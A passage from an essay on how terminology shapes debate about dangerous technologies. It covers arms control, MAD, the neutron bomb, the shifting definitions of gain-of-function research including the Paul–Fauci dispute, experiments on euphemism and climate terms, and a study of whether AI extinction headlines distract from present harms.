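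"Arms control" named a different proposal from disarmament, and its supporters explained the difference, so it was not a euphemism. It was also more definite than "meaningful human control". The case is good evidence for the candour claim, because a technical term let people discuss cooperation with an enemy, and they then specified what they wanted.

The United States and the Soviet Union later signed treaties that restricted missile defences (1972) and removed several kinds of missile from Europe (1987). Nobody can say how much the term contributed, because the Cuban missile crisis had given both governments good reason to negotiate whatever the talks were called.

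The new term may also have made some options harder to raise. Cohn would work out why one arms control proposal was better than another, then realise that both assumed people should manage the arms race rather than end it. Amodei's "pacing" could have a similar effect, because companies can use it to discuss limits on their speed without having to consider whether to stop.

### How "assured destruction" became MAD

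"Assured destruction" was the Pentagon's term for the requirement that the United States be able to absorb a surprise Soviet attack and still destroy about half of Soviet industry and 20–25% of the population. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, needed such a limit in the 1960s because his generals kept asking for more weapons. The Strategic Air Command wanted some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, according to his aide William Kaufmann.

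Kaufmann admitted in 1996 that the doctrine was "a white lie", meant mainly "to try to fend off the Air Force". McNamara's staff had more or less invented the percentages. The term was misleading because it presented a budget limit as a finding about what would deter Moscow, and Cohn suspected strategic language in general of misleading people in this way.

Donald Brennan, Kahn's colleague at the Hudson Institute, disliked the policy for other reasons. He thought it mad that each country should hold the other's population hostage, and wanted missile defences instead. In a 1969 *New York Times* article he put "mutual" in front of "assured destruction", which produced the acronym MAD. Brennan knew the field well, having written the opening essay of the *Daedalus* issue.

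His joke produced a loaded label, but it also made the name more accurate. "Assured destruction" refers only to what would happen to the enemy, and adding "mutual" made it plain that Americans would die as well.

Strategists soon used "MAD" without irony. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* credited Brennan with the acronym but treated it as the ordinary name of the doctrine. U.S. Naval Institute's *Sancho, My Armor, My Sword* (1977) attributed "mutual assured destruction (MAD)" to policymakers of the early 1960s and did not mention that an opponent had named it. The doctrine's supporters had little reason to mind, since they wanted both governments to believe that starting a nuclear war would be mad. Their rivals, who wanted plans for fighting a limited nuclear war, got the acronym NUTS, for "nuclear utilization targeting selection". Scholars such as Amadae still use it.

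The policy survived Brennan's ridicule. Three years after his article, the treaty on missile defences helped to keep both populations exposed. But later administrations added options for smaller strikes on military targets, partly because they shared his moral objection and partly because more accurate missiles and better computers made such strikes easier to plan. The catchy name also misled people. Air & Space Forces Magazine complained in 2001 that people still thought MAD was America's main nuclear doctrine, when it had been one option among several for over thirty years.

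In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapted the phrase "mutual assured destruction" to AI. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing data centres. "Malfunction" is a euphemism here, because it usually describes a machine failing by itself rather than being attacked. The acronym conveys the intended harm much more directly, since to maim is to injure severely.

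MAIM also resembles MAD less than its name suggests. Under MAD, governments threaten to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss, whereas MAIM requires each government to judge from outside how close a rival's research has come to something dangerous, and to strike first. A government could overestimate or underestimate that progress. Brennan's moral objection has less force against MAIM, though, because a data centre is a far smaller target than a city.

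### The neutron bomb

On 6 June 1977 the *Washington Post* ran the headline "Neutron Killer Warhead Buried in ERDA Budget". ERDA was the agency that developed American nuclear weapons. The Army called the device an "enhanced radiation" warhead and wanted it for short-range missiles and artillery in Europe. An ordinary small nuclear warhead releases about 5% of its energy as immediate radiation, but this one released about 80%. It could kill Soviet tank crews through their armour while doing less damage to the West German towns nearby.

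Within weeks people everywhere were talking about the "neutron bomb", which killed people and left buildings standing. European Communists called it the perfect capitalist weapon. American diplomats replied that the weapon suited Communists perfectly, since the capitalists would die and their factories would survive. ADST, an oral history archive, records both this exchange and the frustration of Robert McCloskey, then ambassador to the Netherlands. He said the weapon would do less damage to buildings but might kill more civilians, and "if you can turn that into any kind of public virtue, I defy you".

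The popular description was partly wrong. The warhead did destroy buildings, though over a smaller area, and its designers were not trying to save property for its own sake. But the official name had not helped. Vardamis, an army officer, pointed out in *The Neutron Warhead* (1978) that the Pentagon could "as truthfully" have called it a "reduced blast" warhead. Supporters also described it as "clean". Cohn's "clean bombs" killed with more blast and less radiation, while this warhead did the reverse, so the word could apparently describe either kind of weapon.

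The term "neutron bomb" had existed for 18 years before it caused an uproar in 1977. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017) traces it to a 1959 news report that called the weapon a "death ray", and Congress had debated the weapon openly in the early 1960s. By 1977 the weapon was close to production, the new president had promised to work towards abolishing nuclear weapons, and the *Post* suggested that officials had hidden the programme. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb* called it a well-kept secret, but James Goodby, a diplomat who worked on the affair, remembered it as "not particularly secret", just buried in a budget. Similarly, MIRI's page on pivotal acts was public but little read.

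The uproar had a mixed effect on the debate. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that without the newspaper articles the Army would have deployed the warheads "and nobody would have noticed". Vardamis complained that the anger had crowded out more important questions, above all whether a more usable nuclear weapon would make nuclear war more likely. Both seem right, because the alarming headlines drew attention to the weapon, but many people then argued about its effect on buildings rather than the risk of war.

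President Carter deferred production on 7 April 1978. Accounts of his reasons differ:

- Whitman (1983), in *Press and the Neutron Bomb*, a Harvard case study, cites reports that Carter held back partly because most people thought of the weapon as one that would "kill people but leave buildings intact".
- Some diplomats thought he had moral objections. Others said he had not realised how close the allies were to an agreement, or that he expected the Germans to back out.
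- Viola (2015), in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, used newly declassified documents to dispute both moral qualms and European resistance as explanations. He argues that Carter feared a small nuclear war would grow into a large one, and thought the political disadvantages outweighed the military benefits.

Whitman comes closest to crediting the wording, but he gives more weight to what people believed about the bomb than to its name. Viola's explanation implies that the wording may have mattered too, because the headlines helped to create the political disadvantages. American polls suggest that its effect was slow or limited. In August 1977, after two months of "killer warhead" stories, 44% of respondents favoured building the weapon and 37% did not. Opposition grew to about 47% in 1978, but by then people had also heard months of argument from protesters, allies and the Soviet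 government. The name probably made the weapon harder to support politically, but nobody has shown that Carter would have approved it under a more neutral name.

The delay was also less complete than it sounded. In 1978 Carter announced that he would "defer production of weapons with enhanced radiation effects", but Viola found that he let work on the components go ahead. In March 1980 Carter told a visiting Bavarian leader, "I want you to know that we are still building the neutron bomb." If Viola is right, the word "defer" was misleading. The change of name hid nothing, because Carter had used both names for the weapon in public. Reagan openly ordered production in 1981, though he kept the warheads in the United States.

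## "Gain-of-function" research and its changing names

"Gain-of-function" has at least two meanings. Geneticists use it for any experiment that gives a cell or a virus a new ability, but most people who have heard of it since 2020 think it means making a germ more dangerous. US officials have spent more than a decade looking for a term that covers only the dangerous work. In 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci accused each other of lying, partly because they were using the phrase in different senses.

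### From insulin to bird flu

Geneticists often learn what a gene does by removing it (a loss-of-function experiment) or by adding or changing it (a gain-of-function experiment). Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023), in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, recount how gain-of-function experiments helped show that genes are made of DNA. Cells that make synthetic insulin have also gained a function. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* adds the examples of pest-resistant crops and immune cells that are better at fighting cancer.

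The phrase reached policymakers because of bird flu. In 2011 the public learned that two teams had altered the H5N1 virus to spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. According to *A New Approach*, the two papers were so controversial because the virus needed only a few changes, and critics feared that anyone with basic laboratory skills could reproduce them.

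*COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* (Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall, 2021) traces the policy use of "gain of function" to these two projects. People later applied the phrase to coronavirus experiments, and no single definition is generally accepted.

Virologists were already using the phrase, so nobody seems to have picked it to calm the public. But it works rather like a euphemism when applied to the ferret experiments, because it leaves out which function the virus gained. "Making bird flu spread between mammals" would have been plainer. The phrase has since gained a bad reputation, as Casadevall and colleagues complain. This resembles the euphemism treadmill, except that geneticists still need the old term for their harmless work.

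### Names for regulators

Since 2012 the US government has used a series of terms for the research it wants to watch or stop.

| Term | What it covered | Who gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use research of concern (2012) | Work with listed germs and toxins that somebody could misuse as a weapon | Scientists working with unlisted germs avoided review |
| Gain-of-function funding pause (2014–2017) | Selected studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Critics got a halt, and the affected laboratories lost funding |
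| Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (2017) | Work expected to produce a germ able to cause a pandemic | Laboratories could apply for funding again, and most virologists needed no special review |
| Dual use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (2024) | Both older categories, with more studies in each | Critics got wider review, though less than officials had first proposed |
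| Dangerous gain-of-function research (2025) | Work on any germ or toxin that could lead to one of seven outcomes | Critics got a ban, and some researchers on less risky germs lost funding |

"Dual use" means that the same result could help a vaccine maker or a weapon maker. The term directs attention to terrorists and hostile states, but a virus can also escape from a laboratory whose staff mean no harm. Adding "of concern" doesn't clarify the risk, because the phrase doesn't specify who is concerned or about what.

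The 2017 term, "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", was much more exact. A potential pandemic pathogen is a germ that would probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and probably make many of them seriously ill. It is "enhanced" if someone created it by making a germ more transmissible or virulent. A grant officer can apply these tests to a proposal, and insulin-making bacteria clearly fail them. The word "pandemic" also makes the danger plain.

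However, the test depends on a forecast, and the people who made these forecasts worked for the agencies that funded the research. Suppose a laboratory wants to combine parts of two bat viruses. Reviewers expect the hybrid to infect human cells in a dish but not to spread among people, so they let the work go ahead without special review. It is still a gain-of-function experiment in the geneticist's sense if the hybrid can do something its parents couldn't. If the hybrid turns out to be far more dangerous than expected, the reviewers will still have followed the rule, even though their forecast was wrong.

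### Paul and Fauci

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the Chinese city where Covid-19 first appeared. The money went through a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit. Anthony Fauci ran the part of the NIH that made the grant.

On 11 May 2021 Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, told Fauci at a hearing that the NIH had paid for gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Fauci answered that the NIH "has not ever and does not now fund gain of function research" there, as quoted in The Hill's *Fauci* (2021). In an interview a few hours later, published by PolitiFact, he called Paul's claim "preposterous" (Poynter, 2021), described the work as a "very minor collaboration" and accused Paul of confusing it with creating the pandemic virus.

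Paul raised the subject again on 20 July, citing a paper by the Wuhan virologist Shi Zhengli, who had acknowledged NIH funding. KFF Health News' *Fauci, Paul Trade Accusations Of Lying At Covid Hearing* covers the main points of the argument. Paul said that Shi had combined genetic material from several animal coronaviruses to see whether the results could infect people. Fauci replied that "qualified staff up and down the chain" had judged that this was not gain-of-function. Paul asked whether Fauci was really saying that making an animal virus more transmissible to humans was not gain-of-function. "That is correct," Fauci said, and told Paul that he did not know what he was talking about. He added, "If anybody is lying here, it is you" (quoted in Morris (2021), in *Dr. Fauci to Sen. Rand Paul*).

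Whether the Wuhan work counted depends on the definition:

- In the geneticist's sense it did, because the hybrid viruses had new properties.
- The government's general definition, which Robertson and McDonald, in *Origin of coronavirus remains unclear*, quote, covers research that aims to make germs better at causing disease by raising their pathogenicity or transmissibility. Here experts disagreed.
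- Under the 2017 rule it did not, according to the NIH staff who applied it.

Reason's *Is Anthony Fauci Lying About NIH Funding of Wuhan Lab Research?* quotes Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University biologist and long-standing critic of such research, as saying that the Wuhan laboratory had built new viruses able to infect human cells and laboratory animals, and that this "epitomizes" the work the government had paused in 2014. The virologist Angela Rasmussen disagreed in Roll Call's *Experts weigh in on risky Wuhan study that Fauci, Paul debated* (2021), arguing that scientists can't learn from cells in a dish whether a virus would spread among people. That is a good point about the evidence, but she also took the definition to require increased transmissibility "and" pathogenicity "in humans". The general definition requires only one of the two and doesn't mention humans.

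According to Reason's *Anthony Fauci Gives Misleading, Evasive Answers About NIH-Funded Research at Wuhan Lab*, Fauci accepted at a 2024 House hearing that the Wuhan research met the generic definition of gain-of-function. But he said that whenever he had used the term, he had meant the "codified, regulatory and operative definition" in the 2017 framework.

The 2017 framework concerns "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", so Fauci had answered Paul's question about "gain-of-function" research with the definition of a different term, without telling him. Fauci's "That is correct" is hard to defend on any definition, because making an animal virus more transmissible to humans is an obvious way to produce a potential pandemic pathogen. He was probably thinking of Shi's paper rather than the general question.

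He may still have been speaking honestly, since someone who has worked under a rule for years may come to use the popular name for whatever the rule covers. Some AI researchers similarly say "aligned" without noticing that others mean something else by it. But senators and television viewers could not have known which meaning he intended.

Paul was right about the broad meaning of the term, but he behaved worse in another respect. He suggested that the research was connected to four million deaths from Covid-19, then backed away from the claim. The viruses in the Wuhan study were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have turned into it. An experiment can be gain-of-function research without having caused a pandemic, and the way Paul put the question made this easy to overlook.

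Observers therefore had reason to think either that Fauci had lied or that Paul had smeared him. The Intercept's *Rand Paul’s Attack on Anthony Fauci Chills Scientific Debate Over Gain-of-Function Research* (2021) blamed Paul for turning the subject into a political fight that discouraged scientists from speaking up. Reason, a libertarian magazine, compared the argument to President Clinton's remark about what the meaning of "is" is. The Nation, a left-wing magazine, also criticized Fauci. Its *Fauci’s Truths and Half-Truths About Gain-of-Function Research* argued that few people who heard his denial in May would have known that his institute had supported any work on bat viruses in Wuhan.

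Fauci could have told Paul that the NIH had paid for experiments that combined bat coronaviruses and tested them on human cells, and that many scientists would call this gain-of-function. He could have added that his staff had not sent the experiments for special review because they didn't expect them to produce a virus that could cause a pandemic. Paul would certainly have quoted the first part. But listeners could then have argued about whether the staff's forecast was sensible, which matters more than what to call the work.

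The narrow term worked inside the NIH, where it let officials sort proposals without delaying ordinary biology, but it failed when Fauci relied on it in public under a more familiar name. Nobody has measured how much this reduced trust, and people had many other reasons to distrust health officials during the pandemic. The government evidently thought it had lost some trust, because ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a health department page on the latest rules, lists restoring public trust as one of their aims.

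### The virologists' objection

Many virologists think the term "gain-of-function" should never have entered politics. *Virology under the Microscope*, a 2023 call for calmer debate, calls the phrase "very problematic and inexact" and notes that a large share of biological research uses gain-of-function methods. For example, researchers have given viruses the ability to kill tumours, and US regulators have approved at least two products that rely on viruses with new functions. A law against "gain-of-function research", read literally, would stop this work.

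Critics can reply that nobody has proposed the ban on insulin or cancer treatments that the virologists are arguing against. Ebright used the phrase "gain-of-function research *of concern*" and specified that he meant work that creates new potential pandemic pathogens.

The reply is fair to Ebright, but some politicians were less careful. In October 2021 Paul and Marshall (2021) asked a Senate committee to hold hearings on gain-of-function research. Their letter claimed that the NIH had once suspended funding for "all gain-of-function projects", when the pause had covered only selected ones. They also recalled that in May the Senate had passed, by voice vote, Paul's amendment to restrict federal money for "gain-of-function research". Senators who would never have voted against synthetic insulin could support the amendment because they all knew roughly what Paul meant, but a grant officer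 enforcing such a rule needs to know exactly which research it covers.

Virologists also benefit from the broad term. *Virology under the Microscope* lists useful gain-of-function experiments, including both cancer treatments and the disputed experiments, which found that bird flu can adapt to spread between mammals and that bat coronaviruses threatened people years before Covid-19. The disputed experiments may well have been worth doing. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* explains that researchers hope to recognise dangerous mutations early and prepare vaccines. But each experiment has to be justified separately, and the success of synthetic insulin is irrelevant to that.

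### "Dangerous" gain-of-function

The Biden administration's 2024 policy required special review for more studies than before, without using the disputed phrase. But Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* reports that the policy was narrower than a 2023 proposal that had worried many scientists. Universities had prepared to apply it from 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

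His order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, brought back the popular name with an adjective: "dangerous gain-of-function research". The adjective seems to answer the virologists by excluding harmless work such as making insulin, but reviewers still have to determine whether a particular experiment is dangerous. Calling the research dangerous assumes the result of that review, much as calling a plan a "pivotal act" assumes that it will succeed, and few scientists would want to defend research described that way.

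The definition lists seven outcomes, such as making a germ more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, or "altering the host range" (the kinds of animal or plant it can infect). Another is recreating an extinct germ, although a revived virus need not gain any new function. The definition also requires that the research could produce "significant societal consequences". The order does not specify that these must be harmful, so beneficial consequences, such as a cure, could in principle qualify.

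Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of such work, cautiously supported the order, while other experts found it vague and too broad. The broad term soon stopped some work that few people feared, without satisfying the critics who had campaigned for tighter control. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others were antibody studies with no direct connection to a germ. Officials also missed the order's 120-day deadline for a permanent policy. Reason (2025) found signs that the NIH was still funding risky virology, and quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised the agency on the new rules, calling the delay "very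 disappointing".

The permanent policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It adds the missing word "negative" before "societal consequences". It also adds "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, which have little to do with gain-of-function in the old sense. In the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director welcomed the policy as the first "explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research.

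The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, but allows "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research if an independent board recommends it. The board is an improvement on letting agencies review their own grants, which had made Fauci's appeal to "qualified staff" less convincing. The boundary between the two categories is hard to apply because the policy puts no number on the likelihoods that define them. Research is "dangerous" if it seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so. It is "potential" if it "could potentially" do so, which seems to mean that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood".

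Suppose a laboratory grows tuberculosis bacteria in a new antibiotic to see which mutations let them survive. It is seeking one of the seven outcomes, resistance to a treatment. If a reviewer thinks an escaped strain would infect only a few people, who could take other drugs, the experiment falls outside both categories and needs no special review. If another reviewer thinks the strain could cause serious harm to public health, the government can't fund the same experiment at all. According to a footnote, medical benefits should also be weighed against the harm, but the definition does not explain how a benefit would make an experiment less "dangerous".

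Scientists have to make this judgement about their own work and certify it in writing. If they fail to recognise and report dangerous research, they can lose federal funding and remain ineligible for up to five years. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) called the line between the two categories "ambiguous as written" and complained that the definitions were broad and the penalties high. Lipsitch, who had given the 2025 order cautious support, now said officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him along with Gigi Gronvall, one of the three who had asked in 2021 for a more precise definition. She thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on all infectious disease research.

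Gronvall's guess about motives is hard to check, but vague rules with heavy penalties do give a cautious scientist a reason to avoid the whole area. Voters can easily understand the term "dangerous gain-of-function", but it is hard for a laboratory to apply. Grant officers could apply the 2017 term, but few people outside the field had heard of it or knew how much it excluded.

Officials may still clarify the term. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported in July that the government planned to implement the policy in mid-November. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance, while another gives them 180. Under the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the projects suspended in 2025 stay suspended until the agency sets its own requirements.

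Nine days after the date on the policy, Fauci appeared before a Senate committee that Paul now chaired. Paul opened with the number of people who had died of Covid-19 (transcript in Rev, *Fauci Congressional Hearing*). Fauci refused to answer dozens of questions, citing his constitutional right against self-incrimination (Neergaard and Swenson, 2026, *Fauci invokes the Fifth Amendment and declines to testify*). He called Paul's pursuit of him an "unhinged obsession" (Rogin and Holmes, *Fauci invokes 5th Amendment right during GOP-led hearing on COVID origins*). Gounder (2026), in *Fauci hearing fact-check*, counted six rewritings of the disputed definition in thirteen years.

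The latest definition would not have settled whether the Wuhan experiments were gain-of-function research, because people could still disagree about how likely the experiments were to cause serious harm. But the new policy also bans federal funding for any life sciences research in a "country of concern", and Trump's 2025 order gives China as its example. The NIH could therefore no longer fund the Wuhan work, whether or not it counted as gain-of-function research.

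## What experiments on wording have measured

Experiments can isolate the effect of wording by randomly assigning each person one of two descriptions to read. If the groups are large and the descriptions differ in only one phrase, that phrase probably explains any difference in the answers. The historical cases can't isolate the effect because the wording changed along with much else, and nobody can rerun the argument between Paul and Fauci with different words. Soares's endorsements have a similar weakness because he never sent anyone a milder book.

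### "Torture" and "enhanced interrogation"

The best-known general test of euphemism is *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021), a study of 1,906 US residents. The researchers wrote two versions of each description, one with a harsh term and the other with a milder, related term, such as "torture" and "enhanced interrogation". People who read the milder version judged the action more favourably.

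The experimenters also varied how much they told people about the action. In a conference summary, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2022) report that the choice of term mattered less when the description was detailed, though it still mattered.

This suggests that a mild term works in two ways. Readers told only about "enhanced interrogation" may reasonably picture long hours of questioning, and the details correct that impression. The term also leads readers who know the details to judge what happened more kindly, which is harder to excuse. Most people who hear "pivotal act" get no details, so they resemble the readers whom the name influenced most.

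Participants regarded both the harsh and the mild descriptions as largely truthful, and rated the people who used them as more trustworthy and moral than liars. Few of these participants would probably agree with Leahy and Alfour, who called it lying to hide a belief. These findings help explain why people use mild wording, but they don't settle whether it is honest. In the University of Waterloo's *The truth about doublespeak*, Walker says that people may be able to manipulate language this way "often without correction".

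In politics, though, somebody usually tries to correct it. Walker's thesis, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (2023), covers eight experiments with 4,828 participants. Walker also tested terms that American liberals and conservatives use for the same events. A liberal might say that a new law will "expand voting rights", while a conservative might say that it will "reduce election security". A neutral speaker would say that it relaxes voter ID requirements and expands mail-in voting.

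People found speakers who used their own side's phrase more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who used a neutral description. They thought badly of speakers who used the other side's phrase. Partisan wording also widened the disagreement between Democrats and Republicans about the events described.

So plain wording can make allies trust a speaker less. If the same is true of AI, someone who says "people who put the risk at 20%" to an audience that likes the word "doomers" may seem less trustworthy for using the more accurate phrase. But the evidence comes from survey ratings, and according to PsyPost's *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, the researchers named real-world use of such terms, for instance on social media, as a subject for future work.

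### "Global warming" and "climate change"

Climate policy has the longest record of experiments on a single pair of names. In 2002 the Republican pollster Frank Luntz advised the Bush administration to say "climate change" because it was "less frightening" than "global warming", which had "catastrophic connotations" (quoted in Stefkovics and Zenovitz (2023), *Global warming vs. climate change frames*). A member of one of his focus groups said that climate change "sounds like you're going from Pittsburgh to Fort Lauderdale". Luntz told his readers that he had tested his wording and that it worked.

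President Bush often said "global warming" in his 2001 speeches and almost never in 2002, according to CorpWatch's *Memo Exposes Bush's New Greenwash Strategy*. The timing fits Luntz's advice but doesn't show that the advice caused the change.

Seven years after the memo, *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011) tested the two names on 2,267 members of an online panel run by the RAND Corporation. Half of them read that the world's temperature may have been "going up" over the past 100 years, "a phenomenon sometimes called 'global warming'". The other half read the same statement with "changing" and "climate change" instead. Everyone then chose one of seven answers, from "definitely has not been happening" to "definitely has been happening". The table gives the share who at least leaned towards thinking it had been happening.

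| Respondents | "Global warming" | "Climate change" | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 44.0% | 60.2% | +16.2 |
| Democrats | 86.9% | 86.4% | −0.5 |
| Independents | 69.5% | 74.0% | +4.5 |
| Others | 68.3% | 77.1% | +8.8 |
| Everyone | 67.7% | 74.0% | +6.3 |

Only the differences among Republicans and in the full sample were statistically significant. The "others" group had just 212 people. The panel did not represent the American public, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

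Luntz had recommended "climate change" to politicians who opposed new environmental rules, but in this experiment the term made their voters more willing to accept that there was a problem. Schuldt and colleagues suggest that a cold winter seems to refute "global warming", whereas "climate change" is compatible with any weather. They also searched the websites of 26 American think tanks eight years after Luntz's memo. Contrary to his advice, nine of the 12 conservative ones used "global warming" on more pages than "climate change", while ten of the 14 liberal ones used "climate change" on more.

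However, the experiment changed the question as well as the name, from whether temperatures had been "going up" to whether they had been "changing". Someone who believes that temperatures rise and fall in natural cycles could consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second. Some of the Republicans may have done so, and the experiment can't separate them from those who reacted to the name. "Enhanced interrogation" has the same ambiguity, because it could cover things that are not torture.

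Believing in a problem is also different from worrying about it. In January 2014, another American experiment, with a nationally representative sample, found that people understood "global warming" better than "climate change", felt more strongly about it and were readier to support action against it (Center for Climate Change Communication's *Global Warming vs. Climate Change* (2014)). So Luntz may have been right that his term was less alarming, even though it made the problem easier to believe in. A campaigner choosing between "loss of control" and "extinction" would have the same difficulty, because the term that more people accept might move them less.

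### The effect fades

Two later American studies replicated the 2011 result, according to the review by Stefkovics and Zenovitz. But Soutter and Mottus (2020), in *"Global warming" versus "Climate change"*, then followed the original procedure in a preregistered study of 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, and found that the name had no significant effect on belief. Conservatives still believed less than liberals in all three countries.

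*Shifting views on "global warming" and "climate change" in the United States* (2020) also reports that the choice of term had no effect on whether Americans thought the phenomenon existed. But people were more inclined to blame nature, rather than humans, for "climate change" than for "global warming". Voters who think the cause is natural have less reason to support restrictions on emissions.

In the largest test, Stefkovics and Zenovitz found that choosing "climate change" or "global warming" made little difference when only the name varied. Interviewers telephoned about 30,000 people in 30 European countries in 2021. In three questions that swapped just the names, the choice did not affect how worried people were or whether they blamed human activity. People expected slightly less harm from "climate change", but that result was significant in only one of two kinds of analysis. Voters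 on the left and right reacted much alike. On another question, more people believed in the phenomenon under the "climate change" wording, which resembles the old result. But the other version of that question asked only whether the earth's temperature had increased, without mentioning "global warming", so the two versions made different claims.

The writer Jesse Singal suggests that words matter less once an issue has become political, because people then feel threatened by having the "wrong" view. This is plausible but doesn't quite fit the 2009 data, where wording most affected a group whose party had already taken a side. Or people may have heard both names so often since then that they treat them as interchangeable. If either explanation is right, the names for AI risk might matter more now than they will in ten years, when more people have settled opinions.

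### "Crisis" and "emergency"

In 2019 *The Guardian* did the opposite of what Luntz advised. It announced that it would use "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" instead of "climate change", which its editor, Katharine Viner, thought sounded "rather passive and gentle" for a catastrophe (USC Price School). Soares objects to the word "risks" for much the same reason.

Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, showed people tweeted news stories that used "climate emergency", "climate crisis" or "climate change". The choice of term had no effect on fear, hope, support for policies or plans to take political action, as Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports. "Emergency" slightly reduced how credible and newsworthy people found the story.

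In *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?* (2024), Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra randomly assigned 5,137 US residents to one of five terms. About 70% said they were concerned about "climate change" or "global warming", compared with 65% for "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" and 48% for "climate justice" (figures from Grist). "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" also did not make the problem seem more urgent.

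Familiarity seems to explain the results better than gentleness does, although the university's press office concluded that the gentler approach works better. "Global warming", the term Luntz found frightening, did as well as "climate change". People generally expressed less concern when they did not know a term, and "climate justice", which did worst, refers to fairness rather than being a more alarming name for the same thing. AI safety insiders who want to alarm the public might therefore do better with ordinary words such as "kill" than with a newly coined term, however dramatic, though nobody in these studies read anything about AI.

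Goldwert, Van Bavel and Vlasceanu (2024), in *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action*, tested ten terms, from "greenhouse effect" to "global boiling". Their two experiments included 6,132 people, one covering 63 countries and the other a replication in the United States. Whichever term they saw, 74% of participants in the first experiment and 57% in the second were willing to take climate action. An experiment may find no effect because it was too small, so the researchers also calculated how well the data fitted the assumption that the terms made no difference. The data strongly supported that assumption in both experiments, and the result held across ages, levels of education and political views.

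A writer for the environmental law blog Legal Planet replied that the choice of words matters even if it doesn't inspire anyone to act (*A Crisis in Climate Communications*, 2025). That seems right, since newspapers have reasons to describe things accurately whether or not the wording leads readers to eat less meat.

Luntz had changed his mind about the climate by July 2019, when he told a committee of Senate Democrats that climate change was real and described waking before dawn to see a wildfire less than a mile from his home. He still advised against dwelling on the danger. "Frightening people is easy, but it paralyzes them," he said in his *Testimony of Dr. Frank I. Luntz* (2019), and he wanted campaigners to talk about the benefits of acting. He offered no experimental evidence for this, and Feldman and Hart found that stronger terms neither reduced hope nor made people feel less able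 to act together. But those terms did not increase fear either, so the study could not test how frightened people respond.

### Do extinction stories distract from other harms?

Benthall and others charge that talk of extinction from AI draws attention away from likelier harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, call this the "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested it in three experiments in 2024, on 10,800 people in total, most of them American and the rest British.

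Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions about either threats to humanity's existence, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years and how significant each would be.

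The existential headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower ratings for present harms. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. In the third and largest study, readers of those headlines rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance.

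Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. If none of them were true, about three would still pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the researchers used a stricter test that allows for this. The 0.42-point drop narrowly failed the stricter test and has not been repeated, so it is weak support for the distraction hypothesis. The study as a whole is good evidence against a large, immediate effect on ordinary readers.

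Evidence from rating scales is weaker when applied to newspapers, funders and parliaments. Someone filling in a rating scale can call every problem serious, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose. Critics who worry about distraction often have that kind of choice in mind.

Participants thought catastrophe less likely than present harms, but they rated the impact of each, if it happened, as about equally significant. This is odd, because human extinction would be worse than any amount of misinformation. Perhaps many people didn't picture extinction, or they had already used the top of the scale for lesser harms.

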